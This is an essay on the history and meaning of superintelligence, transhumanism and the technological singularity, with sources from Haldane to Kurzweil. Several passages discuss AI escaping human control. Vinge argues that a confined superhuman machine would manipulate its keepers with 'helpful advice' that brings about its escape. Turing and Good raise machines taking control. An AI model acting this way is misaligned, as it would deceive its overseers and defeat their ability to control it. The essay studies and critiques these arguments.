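# Superintelligence, transhumanism and the technological singularity, and how they differ from practical AI ethics

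## What the three concepts mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Transhumanism is the view that people may, and perhaps should, use technology to go beyond present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by smarter-than-human minds, goes beyond what humans can predict or control. Someone can accept any one of these ideas and reject the other two, but they are easily mistaken for a single doctrine because many of the same people have written about all three and the terms often appear together.

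Practical AI ethics is the study of what people should do about AI systems that exist or will soon be in use, such as biased hiring tools or cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. A typical question is whether an employer may use a particular program to decide which job applicants to interview. Superintelligence raises another moral question about AI, which is whether humans should create minds that surpass their own. Philosophers and policymakers have disagreed for years about whether these two questions belong to one subject, and their disagreement is hard to follow without more precise definitions.

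### AI, AGI and superintelligence

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI as the development of computer systems that can do tasks which typically require human intelligence, such as learning, solving problems and making decisions. This includes both chess programs and chatbots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most such tasks. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, emphasizes economic work. Other writers look for the ability to act independently, or for a measurable effect on the whole economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)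 therefore treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold, and attributes much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive to people using the term for different things.

The definitions share an emphasis on breadth. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be far better than humans at many tasks on the day it appears, because existing models already are. Breadth matters for superintelligence too. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each outdo every human at only one thing, so neither is a superintelligence.

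In a list of frequently asked questions for the World Transhumanist Association, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described a superintelligence as an intellect that could "radically outperform the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and his examples ranged from social skills and wisdom to creativity in science. Many later writers kept his wording. Others use a different standard; Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with large groups of experts. Bostrom's definition does not require a machine built from scratch. He allowed that a superintelligence might be a human mind copied into a computer and then improved, or a biological brain that drugs and implants had gradually enlarged. The definition also does not specify a speed of arrival, so an intellect that took two centuries to build would still qualify.

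### Transhumanism and the posthuman

Bostrom's 2003 text also formally defines transhumanism, as a movement whose members believe that it is possible and desirable to use reason to improve the human condition in fundamental ways. The definition emphasizes technologies that would end ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. Whether such changes are possible is a question for biology and engineering. A critic can accept that they are possible and still deny that they are desirable.

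In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More, the philosopher whose 1990 essay gave the word "transhumanism" its modern use, calls it a life philosophy. He groups it with secular humanism and Confucianism, which guide conduct without appeal to the supernatural. Humanists have mostly relied on education and culture to improve people. Transhumanists want to add technology, because they do not think human nature is fixed or that anyone owes it loyalty. Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values*, calls human nature a work in progress. Transhumanism is usually permissive, and Bostrom wanted people to be free to choose or refuse enhancement and others to respect either choice.

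To transhumanists, a posthuman is a being whose capacities go so far beyond present human limits that it may no longer count as human. Bostrom added that the word does not imply that humans have died out. He wrote that a posthuman could be a wholly artificial intelligence, an enhanced copy of a human mind running on a computer, or a biological human profoundly changed by many smaller alterations. A superintelligent machine could count as posthuman, and Bostrom noted that many transhumanists would like to become superintelligent themselves. But the concepts differ, because a person with an ordinary mind whom medicine had freed from ageing and disease would be some way towards posthumanity and nowhere near superintelligence.

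### Three readings of "singularity"

The singularity is the least settled of the three ideas. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group concerned with advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were using one name for three different theses. He separated a modest core claim from a strong one in each.

Yudkowsky linked the accelerating-change reading of the singularity to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. On this reading, new technology helps produce further technology, so change speeds up from one century to the next and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive.

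The event-horizon reading comes from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who gave the word "singularity" its present sense. He argued that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once there are smarter minds, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong claim, as Yudkowsky states it, is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. He illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Knowing where Deep Blue will move requires playing chess as well as it does, so knowing what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent as that mind. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because a spectator who can't foresee any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence that it will win.

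The third reading is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones, increasingly quickly. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky compared the strong claim to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements multiply and produce superintelligence before reaching any physical limit. He named the British statistician I. J. Good and himself as advocates.

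Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The strong event-horizon claim implies that no such prediction is possible, while the strong explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too slow, since progress would by then run at the speed of machines. Bostrom had made part of the same point four years earlier, arguing that a very abrupt change need not be unpredictable and that anyone who asserts both abruptness and unpredictability must argue for each separately.

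In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or has no defined value, and this separate meaning adds to the confusion. Suppose that some measure of technological capability doubles every year. This is exponential growth, and the measure soon becomes enormous but is finite on any given date. Now suppose that the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on. The times 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx, while the hyperbolic example follows dx/dt = kx², whose solution x₀/(1 − kx₀t) becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). Genewein and colleagues point out that only hyperbolic growth leads to a real singularity, though people now use the word for almost any very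 rapid take-off in AI. They also regard sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption, because friction in finite systems usually slows growth well before the infinite point and bends the curve into an S.

Speakers often don't say which reading they mean. In 2026 several technology executives announced that the singularity had begun. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, explained it in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, as AI speeding up science until humans find it hard to keep up. That is close to accelerating change, but Clark titled the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and quoted a passage from Vinge that also describes minds creating still more intelligent minds. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said much the same thing on a podcast, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has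 arrived* (2026) explained the term as AI that can improve itself, which is the explosion reading.

The payments company Stripe told its investors that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's evidence was a 50 per cent rise in sign-ups in a year and a more than twofold increase in the number of firms incorporating through one of its products. These figures are evidence about the pace of change, at least among Stripe's customers, but not about whether any machine is improving itself or whether the future has become unpredictable. Stripe conceded in its letter that the term is fuzzy.

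### How the ideas come apart

A superintelligence could arrive without a singularity. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, contrasts a sudden "hard takeoff" with a slower, incremental path from AGI to superintelligence, in which the machines stay relatively stable and never enter exponential cycles of self-improvement. Arithmetic from Genewein and colleagues shows how this might happen. They estimate that effective compute, which is the computing power available for AI adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. (The factors are roughly 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending and 3 for better algorithms, which multiply to 11.25.) If ability rose in proportion to compute, it would rise exponentially. But if each further step in ability required ten times as much compute as the last, the same growth would produce only one step a year. Machines would pass the median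 person, then the best experts, then whatever threshold defines superintelligence, while improving by about the same amount each year.

A defender of the event-horizon reading might answer that prediction fails once such minds exist, however gradually they arrived. That is a fair reply to part of the case, but it means giving up the idea of a sudden break. People would also have had years of experience with slightly less capable machines on which to base their expectations.

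Radical life extension, a central transhumanist aim, does not require AI, and someone can support it without holding any opinion about thinking machines. Bostrom argued in 2003 that curing diseases one by one would not be enough to lengthen healthy life substantially, and that medicine would also have to slow ageing or replace worn-out cells and tissues. He listed gene therapy, stem cells and therapeutic cloning as the means. In practice life extension and AI may overlap, since researchers now use AI to identify candidate drugs, as Clark told the IMF. But AI is a laboratory tool in that work, and the arguments for and against longer lives would be the same if biologists found the treatments without it.

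Change could also accelerate with no single superhuman mind behind it. The economist Robin Hanson divides human history into three eras of exponential growth, and in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the doubling time at a quarter of a million years for foragers, about a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industry. No new kind of mind appeared at either transition. Hanson expects another such jump, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he argued that enough machines of merely human ability could cause it, and imagined billions of them at work. Three eras are a very small sample from which to forecast a fourth. But even if the forecast is wrong, the scenario makes sense, and it shows that accelerating change and superintelligence are separate ideas, because no individual worker in it is cleverer than a capable person.

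Genewein and colleagues describe a nearer version, which they call cognitive industrialization. They assume that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by three quarters each year, which they consider conservative. A job that costs $1 billion in computing today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Work that only the richest laboratories can now afford would become an ordinary purchase, with large effects on employment and the economy, even if the best AI systems never improved. This acceleration would occur whether or not a vast number of such systems working together counted as a superintelligence. That depends on the definition, and they allow a collective of millions of copies to count as one.

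### An entity, an event and an outlook

The three ideas are easy to separate because they are different kinds of thing. A superintelligence is a possible entity, so one can ask whether it could exist, how people might build it and what it could do. The singularity is a possible event or process, so it can have a date, and forecasts of it can be wrong. Transhumanism is a moral outlook. People can find it attractive or repellent and argue about its values, but it does not depend on a particular machine arriving on schedule. More insists that transhumanism "says much about goals but nothing about specific means or schedules", and that no particular prediction is essential to it. He concedes that it rests on a general expectation that technology will keep advancing, so evidence about technological progress still bears on it.

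A person can therefore be convinced that superintelligence is coming and dread it. Someone else can hope to live for three hundred years and think that machines will never match skilled human workers. Bostrom reported that transhumanists differed widely over how likely a singularity was.

The employer with the hiring tool needs none of this vocabulary to examine the existing software and decide whether to use it on applicants. Whether humanity should create minds that surpass it draws on all three ideas: what such a mind would be, how fast it might arrive, and whether there is anything wrong with humans ceasing to be the most capable beings they know of. These two questions seem to differ in more than timing. Altman and Clark hold that the future the second question concerns has already begun, but even if they are right and both questions need an answer this year, the two are still not much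 alike.

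## Human enhancement and thinking machines as separate ideas, 1923 to 1965

Human enhancement and thinking machines, which later writers grouped together, began as separate ideas with different authors and aims. In the 1920s a few scientists in Britain began to ask how biology and engineering might change the human species, but they said little about intelligent machines. Around 1950 some of the mathematicians who had worked on the first computers, and who had no plans for changing people, began to ask what would happen if a machine thought better than its makers.

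### Haldane's biological inventions

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1923), in *Daedalus, or, Science and the Future*, came close to starting both discussions. He read the paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, and opened with his memory of a 1915 battle in which the shell-bursts looked like the protagonists and the soldiers like their servants. He then asked whether the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had been right to imagine machines taking over one human activity after another and finally taking control of the planet from humanity. But he did not pursue the question. He thought the centre of scientific interest had moved from physics to biology, and most of the paper is about biology.

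Haldane defined a biological invention as a new, mainly biological relationship between humans and other species, or between one human and another. He counted six up to then, including the domestication of animals and the artificial control of conception. He argued that such inventions strike people at first as perversions and later become rituals that nobody questions. His example was that people who drink milk every day would be revolted at the thought of drinking any of a cow's other secretions. Haldane was preparing his audience for his own proposals, and the argument does weaken disgust as evidence against a new technique. But it can't show that any particular technique is good, since people may also have been right to feel disgust at things that never caught on.

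His main proposal, which he called ectogenesis, was to grow babies outside the mother's body. He presented it through an imaginary history essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" of the 2070s, in which two scientists produce the first such child in 1951 and France is producing 60,000 a year by 1968. Eventually women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of British children. An ovary kept in fluid yields an egg every month for up to twenty years, so a small number of selected men and women can be the parents of the next generation. The undergraduate credits this selection with more first-class music, fewer convictions for theft, and saving civilisation from the higher fertility of "less desirable" people.

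Speaking for himself, Haldane ridiculed the popular idea of an official who would assign people their partners, a compound of "the policeman, the priest and the procurer". Eugenists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Haldane objected to this method and expected science to achieve their ends in another way, though somebody would still have to choose the parents. He imagined election posters three centuries later that promised voters more musicians, or a prehensile tail for their great-grandchildren. He admitted that ectogenesis would be intolerable while relations between classes and sexes remained as they were, and he thought the future hopeful only if people could adjust their morality to their powers.

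He expected medicine to abolish disease and make death "a physiological event like sleep", which would come at the end of a completed life's work and leave little to regret. He did not share the later transhumanist wish for very long lives. He looked mainly to the next generation for improvement. He thought drugs and hormones might one day do as much for living people, but physiologists did not yet know enough for him to guess how.

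### Bernal's new species

According to the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis*, *Daedalus* launched To-day and To-morrow, a series of short speculative books. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal contributed a much more radical volume, *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (Bernal, 1929), which treated the three traditional enemies of the soul as obstacles to scientific progress. The world was the physical environment, which people would master and then leave by rocket. The flesh was the body, which Bernal expected surgery and engineering to replace bit by bit, until the brain lived on in machinery and linked brains gave up their separate individuality. A newspaper summary from December 1929, *The Man of the Future*, carried the subheading "Brain in machinery network".

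The devil was people's own desires and confusions. Bernal considered it the hardest of the three enemies to deal with, because psychology was hardly more advanced than physics had been in Aristotle's time. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) calls this part the key to the book, and there is a good case for that, since Bernal thought success against the other two enemies depended on dealing with the devil.

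Bernal conceded that the whole scheme seemed unbelievable. He described it as "not so much a fulfilling as a transformation of humanity", which would amount to creating one or more new species, and gave it "about an even chance" of happening in some form. He gave no date, so nobody can say that the estimate has failed. He had also begun the book by warning that human reason had never learnt to separate the future people desire from the future that will happen regardless, and this warning applies to his own estimate.

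Bernal's new species would be posthuman in almost exactly the modern sense, but it would descend from people. The machinery would keep human brains alive and connect them to each other.

### What Huxley meant by transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley (1957) suggested the name "transhumanism" for a milder belief, that the human species can transcend itself. In "Transhumanism", the opening essay of a collection, he compared humanity to someone who has been made managing director of the business of evolution without being asked and cannot refuse the job. He argued that human activity already determines the future direction of evolution on earth, so people can only choose whether to direct it knowingly.

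Huxley explained "transhumanism" as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realising new possibilities of human nature. This is a kind of fulfilment, and Bernal had expressly said that his own scheme was not. Bernal's brain in a network of machinery would be hard to describe as "man remaining man". Yet Huxley also hoped for a new kind of existence, as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an early human of a different species. The two statements are compatible if he meant a change in how people live and what they know, with their biology left much as it is. But the comparison with Peking man suggests a more drastic change, which he did not rule out.

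Huxley had been a committed eugenicist since his student days at Oxford before the First World War, and he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after the essay appeared. His eugenics helps explain whose improvement he had in mind. He wanted the species to transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", not through an exceptional individual here and there, and he wrote in the same essay that the quality of people mattered more than their quantity. To a eugenicist, raising the quality of a population meant influencing who had children, which would require some authority to decide which qualities counted. Huxley's belief in eugenics does not refute transhumanism, however, and the passage in which he introduced the word does not mention breeding.

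That makes Huxley's version a collective project, whereas Bostrom's, nearly half a century later, left each person free to accept or refuse enhancement. Someone can consistently support one and oppose the other. The organised movement that later adopted Huxley's word therefore took over a name and a general hope. A critic who wants to show that it also took over eugenics needs evidence from what its members proposed.

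### Turing on machines that take control

The British mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed machines that outthink people in two talks in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), given on a BBC radio discussion programme, he assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow. He expected them to surpass human abilities soon, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, referring his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing treated Butler's vision as the probable outcome, whereas Haldane had only raised it as a question in 1923, but he spent only a sentence or two on how it would happen. His machines improve through experience and conversation, and he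 did not suggest that they would design their successors.

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the other talk, in which Turing considered keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". Even if this worked, he thought, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. A reliable switch would therefore solve his worry about losing control, but not his separate worry that humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings around.

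### Ulam, von Neumann and the word "singularity"

The word "singularity" came from a different conversation, between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam (1958) recalled it in *John von Neumann*, a memoir written after von Neumann's death in 1957. They had discussed how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster. These changes appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

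Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity", and he placed the sentence among anecdotes about von Neumann's character. He did not mention intelligent machines in it, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata and took a strong interest in the nervous system. Vernor Vinge later observed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. The sentence supports the accelerating-change reading and, to some extent, the event-horizon reading, but not the intelligence explosion.

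The word "essential" may be significant, because mathematicians distinguish several kinds of singularity. The function 1/z has a pole at zero, meaning that its size grows without limit however z approaches zero. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through positive numbers but shrinks toward zero as z approaches through negative ones. If z can be any complex number, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any region around zero, however small. An essential singularity is therefore a better image for an unpredictable future than for infinite growth. Both men knew the difference, but a phrase from a friendly conversation is weak evidence that the technical meaning was intended.

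Von Neumann's reputation doesn't make the remark a reliable forecast either. Ulam admired his predictions about the Second World War, but also recorded that von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately afterwards.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Neither Turing nor Ulam had given a reason to expect a runaway process. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, developed a paper that he had drafted in 1963 from talks at two scientific meetings. Most of its fifty or so pages concern how groups of brain cells might represent meaning, because Good thought that designers would first need to understand more about the brain or about human thought. The argument for which people remember the paper takes up one paragraph:

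1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

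The third step nearly follows from the first two. If people managed to design the first machine, and the machine is a far better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their design, and so improve itself. The argument has a small gap, because Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, while a large organisation drawing on decades of earlier research would probably build it. The machine could outthink every engineer there individually and still be a worse designer than all of them together. Good could close this gap by raising the standard in his definition.

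The fourth step is much less secure. It depends on an assumption Good did not state, that each improvement is at least as easy for the machine making it as the previous improvement was for the machine before. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later machine adds half as much as the one before, the scores run 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on, and never reach 120. Every machine designs a better one, as in the third step, but there is no intelligence explosion. Or suppose every machine improves on the last by 10 per cent, but each redesign takes twice as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year, ten redesigns take 1,023 years and raise the score to about 259.

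An explosion happens only if the designers' ability grows fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of the remaining work. Good came closest to defending this assumption when he remarked that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. Even if he was right, his remark covers only the first step above human level, and an explosion would require many more. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with explicit premises, and researchers have since looked for evidence on whether improvements get harder.

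The proviso about docility assumes that people will learn from the machine how to control it, so the machine must already be cooperative enough to give them an honest and usable answer. Good did not explain how anyone would ensure that. In a 1959 report he had put the condition differently. He wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Designers would have to do different work to meet each condition, because a docile machine does what its owners tell it, whereas a machine with the right aim might serve them well without being told.

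Good opened his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. A few pages later, he wrote that the machine's value would be enormous but could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. By 1998, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", as he said in an autobiographical note that the writer James Barrat later made public.

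He also asked whether such a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one, questions that did not apply to the payroll computers of 1965.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. This does not undermine his argument, which is about what would happen once such a machine existed. He was more accurate about the technology. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading AI models of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks. Like Bernal, Good thought the future depended on combining brain science with engineering, but he wanted to understand the human brain so that a machine could do its work, and he did not propose improving the brain itself.

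## How the singularity got its name and a movement, 1983 to 2005

Good's ideas about machines and Huxley's ideas about people did not depend on each other. Vernor Vinge combined them by treating smarter machines and smarter people as different ways of reaching the same event, which he named the singularity.

### Vinge's singularity

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to an interview in the *Singularity* entry of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. In January 1983 he published the idea in a roughly 900-word article in the magazine Omni, comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. He thought the idea already troubled other science-fiction writers. He wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world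 intelligible. This shows how fast some imaginative people expected technology to move, but it isn't evidence that they were right.

Vinge made the full case ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
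- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Good's argument had covered only the awakened computer. Linking people more closely with computers and improving their brains are forms of human enhancement, which Haldane and Bernal had written about. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, because if one failed, the others could still be open. But he also noted that all of them except the biological one depended largely on better computer hardware, so a hardware obstacle could block three of the four.

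Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of hardware. He wrote that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave fixed dates and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without superintelligence, although he had predicted only the means to create it by then. The 2030 date is still four years away, and the executives who announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun did so within his range.

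Vinge also described how his prediction could fail. If brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the complex work of designing chips. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip, and computing power per dollar kept rising.

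### Why he thought prediction would fail

Vinge's argument about prediction starts from evolution. Natural selection tests solutions slowly, by letting animals live or die. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

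Vinge thought a difference in the kind of thinking would matter more than speed. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman" and used "strong superhumanity" for minds that think in a different way. A dog's mind running at high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without having a single human insight. He suggested that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows and could copy or merge parts of themselves. He doubted that ordinary ideas of good and evil would fit them, because those ideas assume separate persons who stay the same.

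The journalist Kevin Kelly quoted Vinge as saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", a remark archived by Elon University. Vinge did not write as if he believed this, since his 1993 essay discusses human extinction, immortality and a future in which machines of human ability do menial work inside larger minds. The comparison with animals may also exaggerate the gap. Unlike dogs, which cannot form any theory of human thought, people have general theories of computation, logic and evolution that might apply to minds very unlike their own. They could still fail to follow what such a mind was thinking.

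Vinge was more pessimistic than Good about control. He argued that a superhuman machine would eventually escape if people kept it locked up and used only its answers, as some proposed. He compared it to a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. For every minute they spent on a request, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan, and would sooner or later think of "helpful advice" that happened to bring about an escape. He argued that building strict rules into the machine would also fail, because the rules would make it less capable than unrestricted rivals and competition would favour the rivals. He thought government bans would fail too, since whoever ignored a ban would gain an economic or military advantage.

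In his argument about competition, Vinge assumes that making a machine safer always makes it less capable. But a machine that did what its owners wanted might also be a more useful product, and competition would then favour it. Vinge considered only rules strict enough to constrain a superhuman mind, and his assumption is more plausible for those.

### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification, would probably be easier than building an artificial mind from nothing. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making the human brain. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

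Most of his proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer, and he wanted people to have network access without sitting at a desk. He also considered direct links to the nervous system. He thought a connection of 100 bits per second would greatly help people who could not communicate freely after a stroke. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a vast web of electrodes with great precision. He thought the Internet, as a combination of people and machines, was advancing faster than anything else on his list and might reach the singularity first.

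Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also the safer approach, but admitted that he could not. One of his informal reviewers had warned that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought people had evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. Even so, the best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors. By then, other people were already organising around that hope.

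### More and the Extropians

According to Max More, transhumanists coined their name independently and found Huxley's essay only years later, so the movement may not have taken even the word from him. In 1990 More defined transhumanism as philosophies of life that use science and technology, guided by principles that promote life, to continue and accelerate "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". Huxley had wanted "man remaining man", a condition More dropped. More also wrote of intelligent life where Huxley had written of humanity, so a machine could in principle continue the evolution More described.

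In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) quotes another passage of the 1990 essay, in which More listed the technologies that would transform people's lives, including "artificial ultraintelligence", life extension and space habitation. The first term is almost Good's own, and it shows that Good's machine had a place in the transhumanist programme three years before Vinge's essay.

More was born Max O'Connor, grew up in Bristol and chose his new surname as a reminder to keep improving. In 1988, as a graduate student in California, he founded the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, and their followers became known as Extropians. An email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and regular conferences from 1994. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met programmers, philosophy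 graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, near Los Angeles. *Extropy* had several thousand subscribers before it moved online in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

Their first fixed list of principles had five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. Spontaneous order, the political one, expressed the belief that free people dealing with each other in a market produce better order than a state can impose. Hughes traces this belief to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand.

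The Extropians wanted to improve themselves, but some were thinking about successors to humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the main speaker at the 1994 conference, argued that robots would inevitably supersede humans. When a critic asked him about the social consequences, he replied that these were largely irrelevant because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Hughes suggests that many Extropians thought they could avoid being left behind by working individually to stay at the forefront of technology, and so become posthuman in time.

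### What the Declaration asserts

In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the association aimed to serve transhumanists of every political persuasion and to make the subject academically respectable by freeing it from the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. That April, Bostrom told contributors in an email headed *Transhumanist Declaration* that a usable text was ready (Bostrom, 1998).

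*The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) names 22 authors, including More and Bostrom. The early version that Hughes reprints makes seven points. It predicts that technology will radically change humanity, and foresees that people could redesign the human condition, including ageing, suffering, the limits of "human and artificial intellects" and confinement to Earth. It calls for systematic research into these developments and argues that openness to new technology is likely to work out better than prohibition. It also claims that people who wish to extend their mental and physical capacities have a moral right to do so. The declaration warns that it would be a tragedy if unnecessary bans prevented the benefits or if advanced technology destroyed intelligent life. It asks for forums for rational debate and a social order able to act on responsible decisions,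 and commits to the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, but to no political party.

The claim of a moral right does not follow from the prediction. Someone could agree that technology will transform humanity and still conclude that governments should severely restrict it. The Transhumanist Declaration partly links the two by arguing that prohibition would make things worse, but the short text gives no evidence for this. Later editors moderated it. The 2009 version says that humanity "stands to be profoundly affected", replaces the moral right with support for wide personal choice, and calls reducing the risk of human extinction an urgent priority.

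### Libertarians and social democrats

Hughes, a sociologist who supported the social-democratic wing, contrasted the Declaration with the Extropian principles. He thought the Extropians generally dismissed talk of catastrophe or left it to the market, while the Association's founders expected governments and public debate to help prevent it. His evidence about the Extropians includes a poll of their email list in early 2002, in which 56 per cent called themselves libertarian or anarchist, more than 80 per cent were men and more than half were under thirty. The respondents may not represent everyone on the list, but the political leaning is clear. More himself had moved by then, replacing "spontaneous order" in 2000 with "open society", a principle he considered compatible with several kinds of liberal state.

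Both wings would let an adult take a safe drug that improved memory. They disagreed about who should establish that it was safe and who should pay for people who could not afford it. Libertarians preferred to leave both matters to the market. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, Hughes argued for "democratic transhumanism", in which the state regulates new technologies for safety and makes them available to everyone. The Association's FAQ took a middle position. Its contributors conceded that the rich might buy greater intelligence first and then use it to become richer. They opposed a ban, but suggested that a society that found the inequality unacceptable could raise taxes and provide genetic enhancements through social security.

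The movement also had to deal with an advocate of coercive eugenics on its fringe. Hughes reports that in 2000 members discovered a neo-Nazi site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites. The site described itself as transhumanist and demanded state-enforced breeding. The ring's owner refused to expel it and closed the whole ring instead. Early in 2002 the Association, the movement's main organisation, voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism.

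### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil did the most to present the singularity as a forecast with data behind it. He had set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution and explained its acceleration in three steps:

1. Each stage of progress supplies better methods for making the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially.
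2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the exponential growth itself gets faster.
3. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, and then a new method replaces it and growth continues.

His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, which showed how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. From 1910 to 1950 the figure took three years to double. The doubling time then fell to two years, where it stayed until 1966, and it was down to a single year by the time he wrote. The chart used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and his line curved upwards because the doubling time was shrinking.

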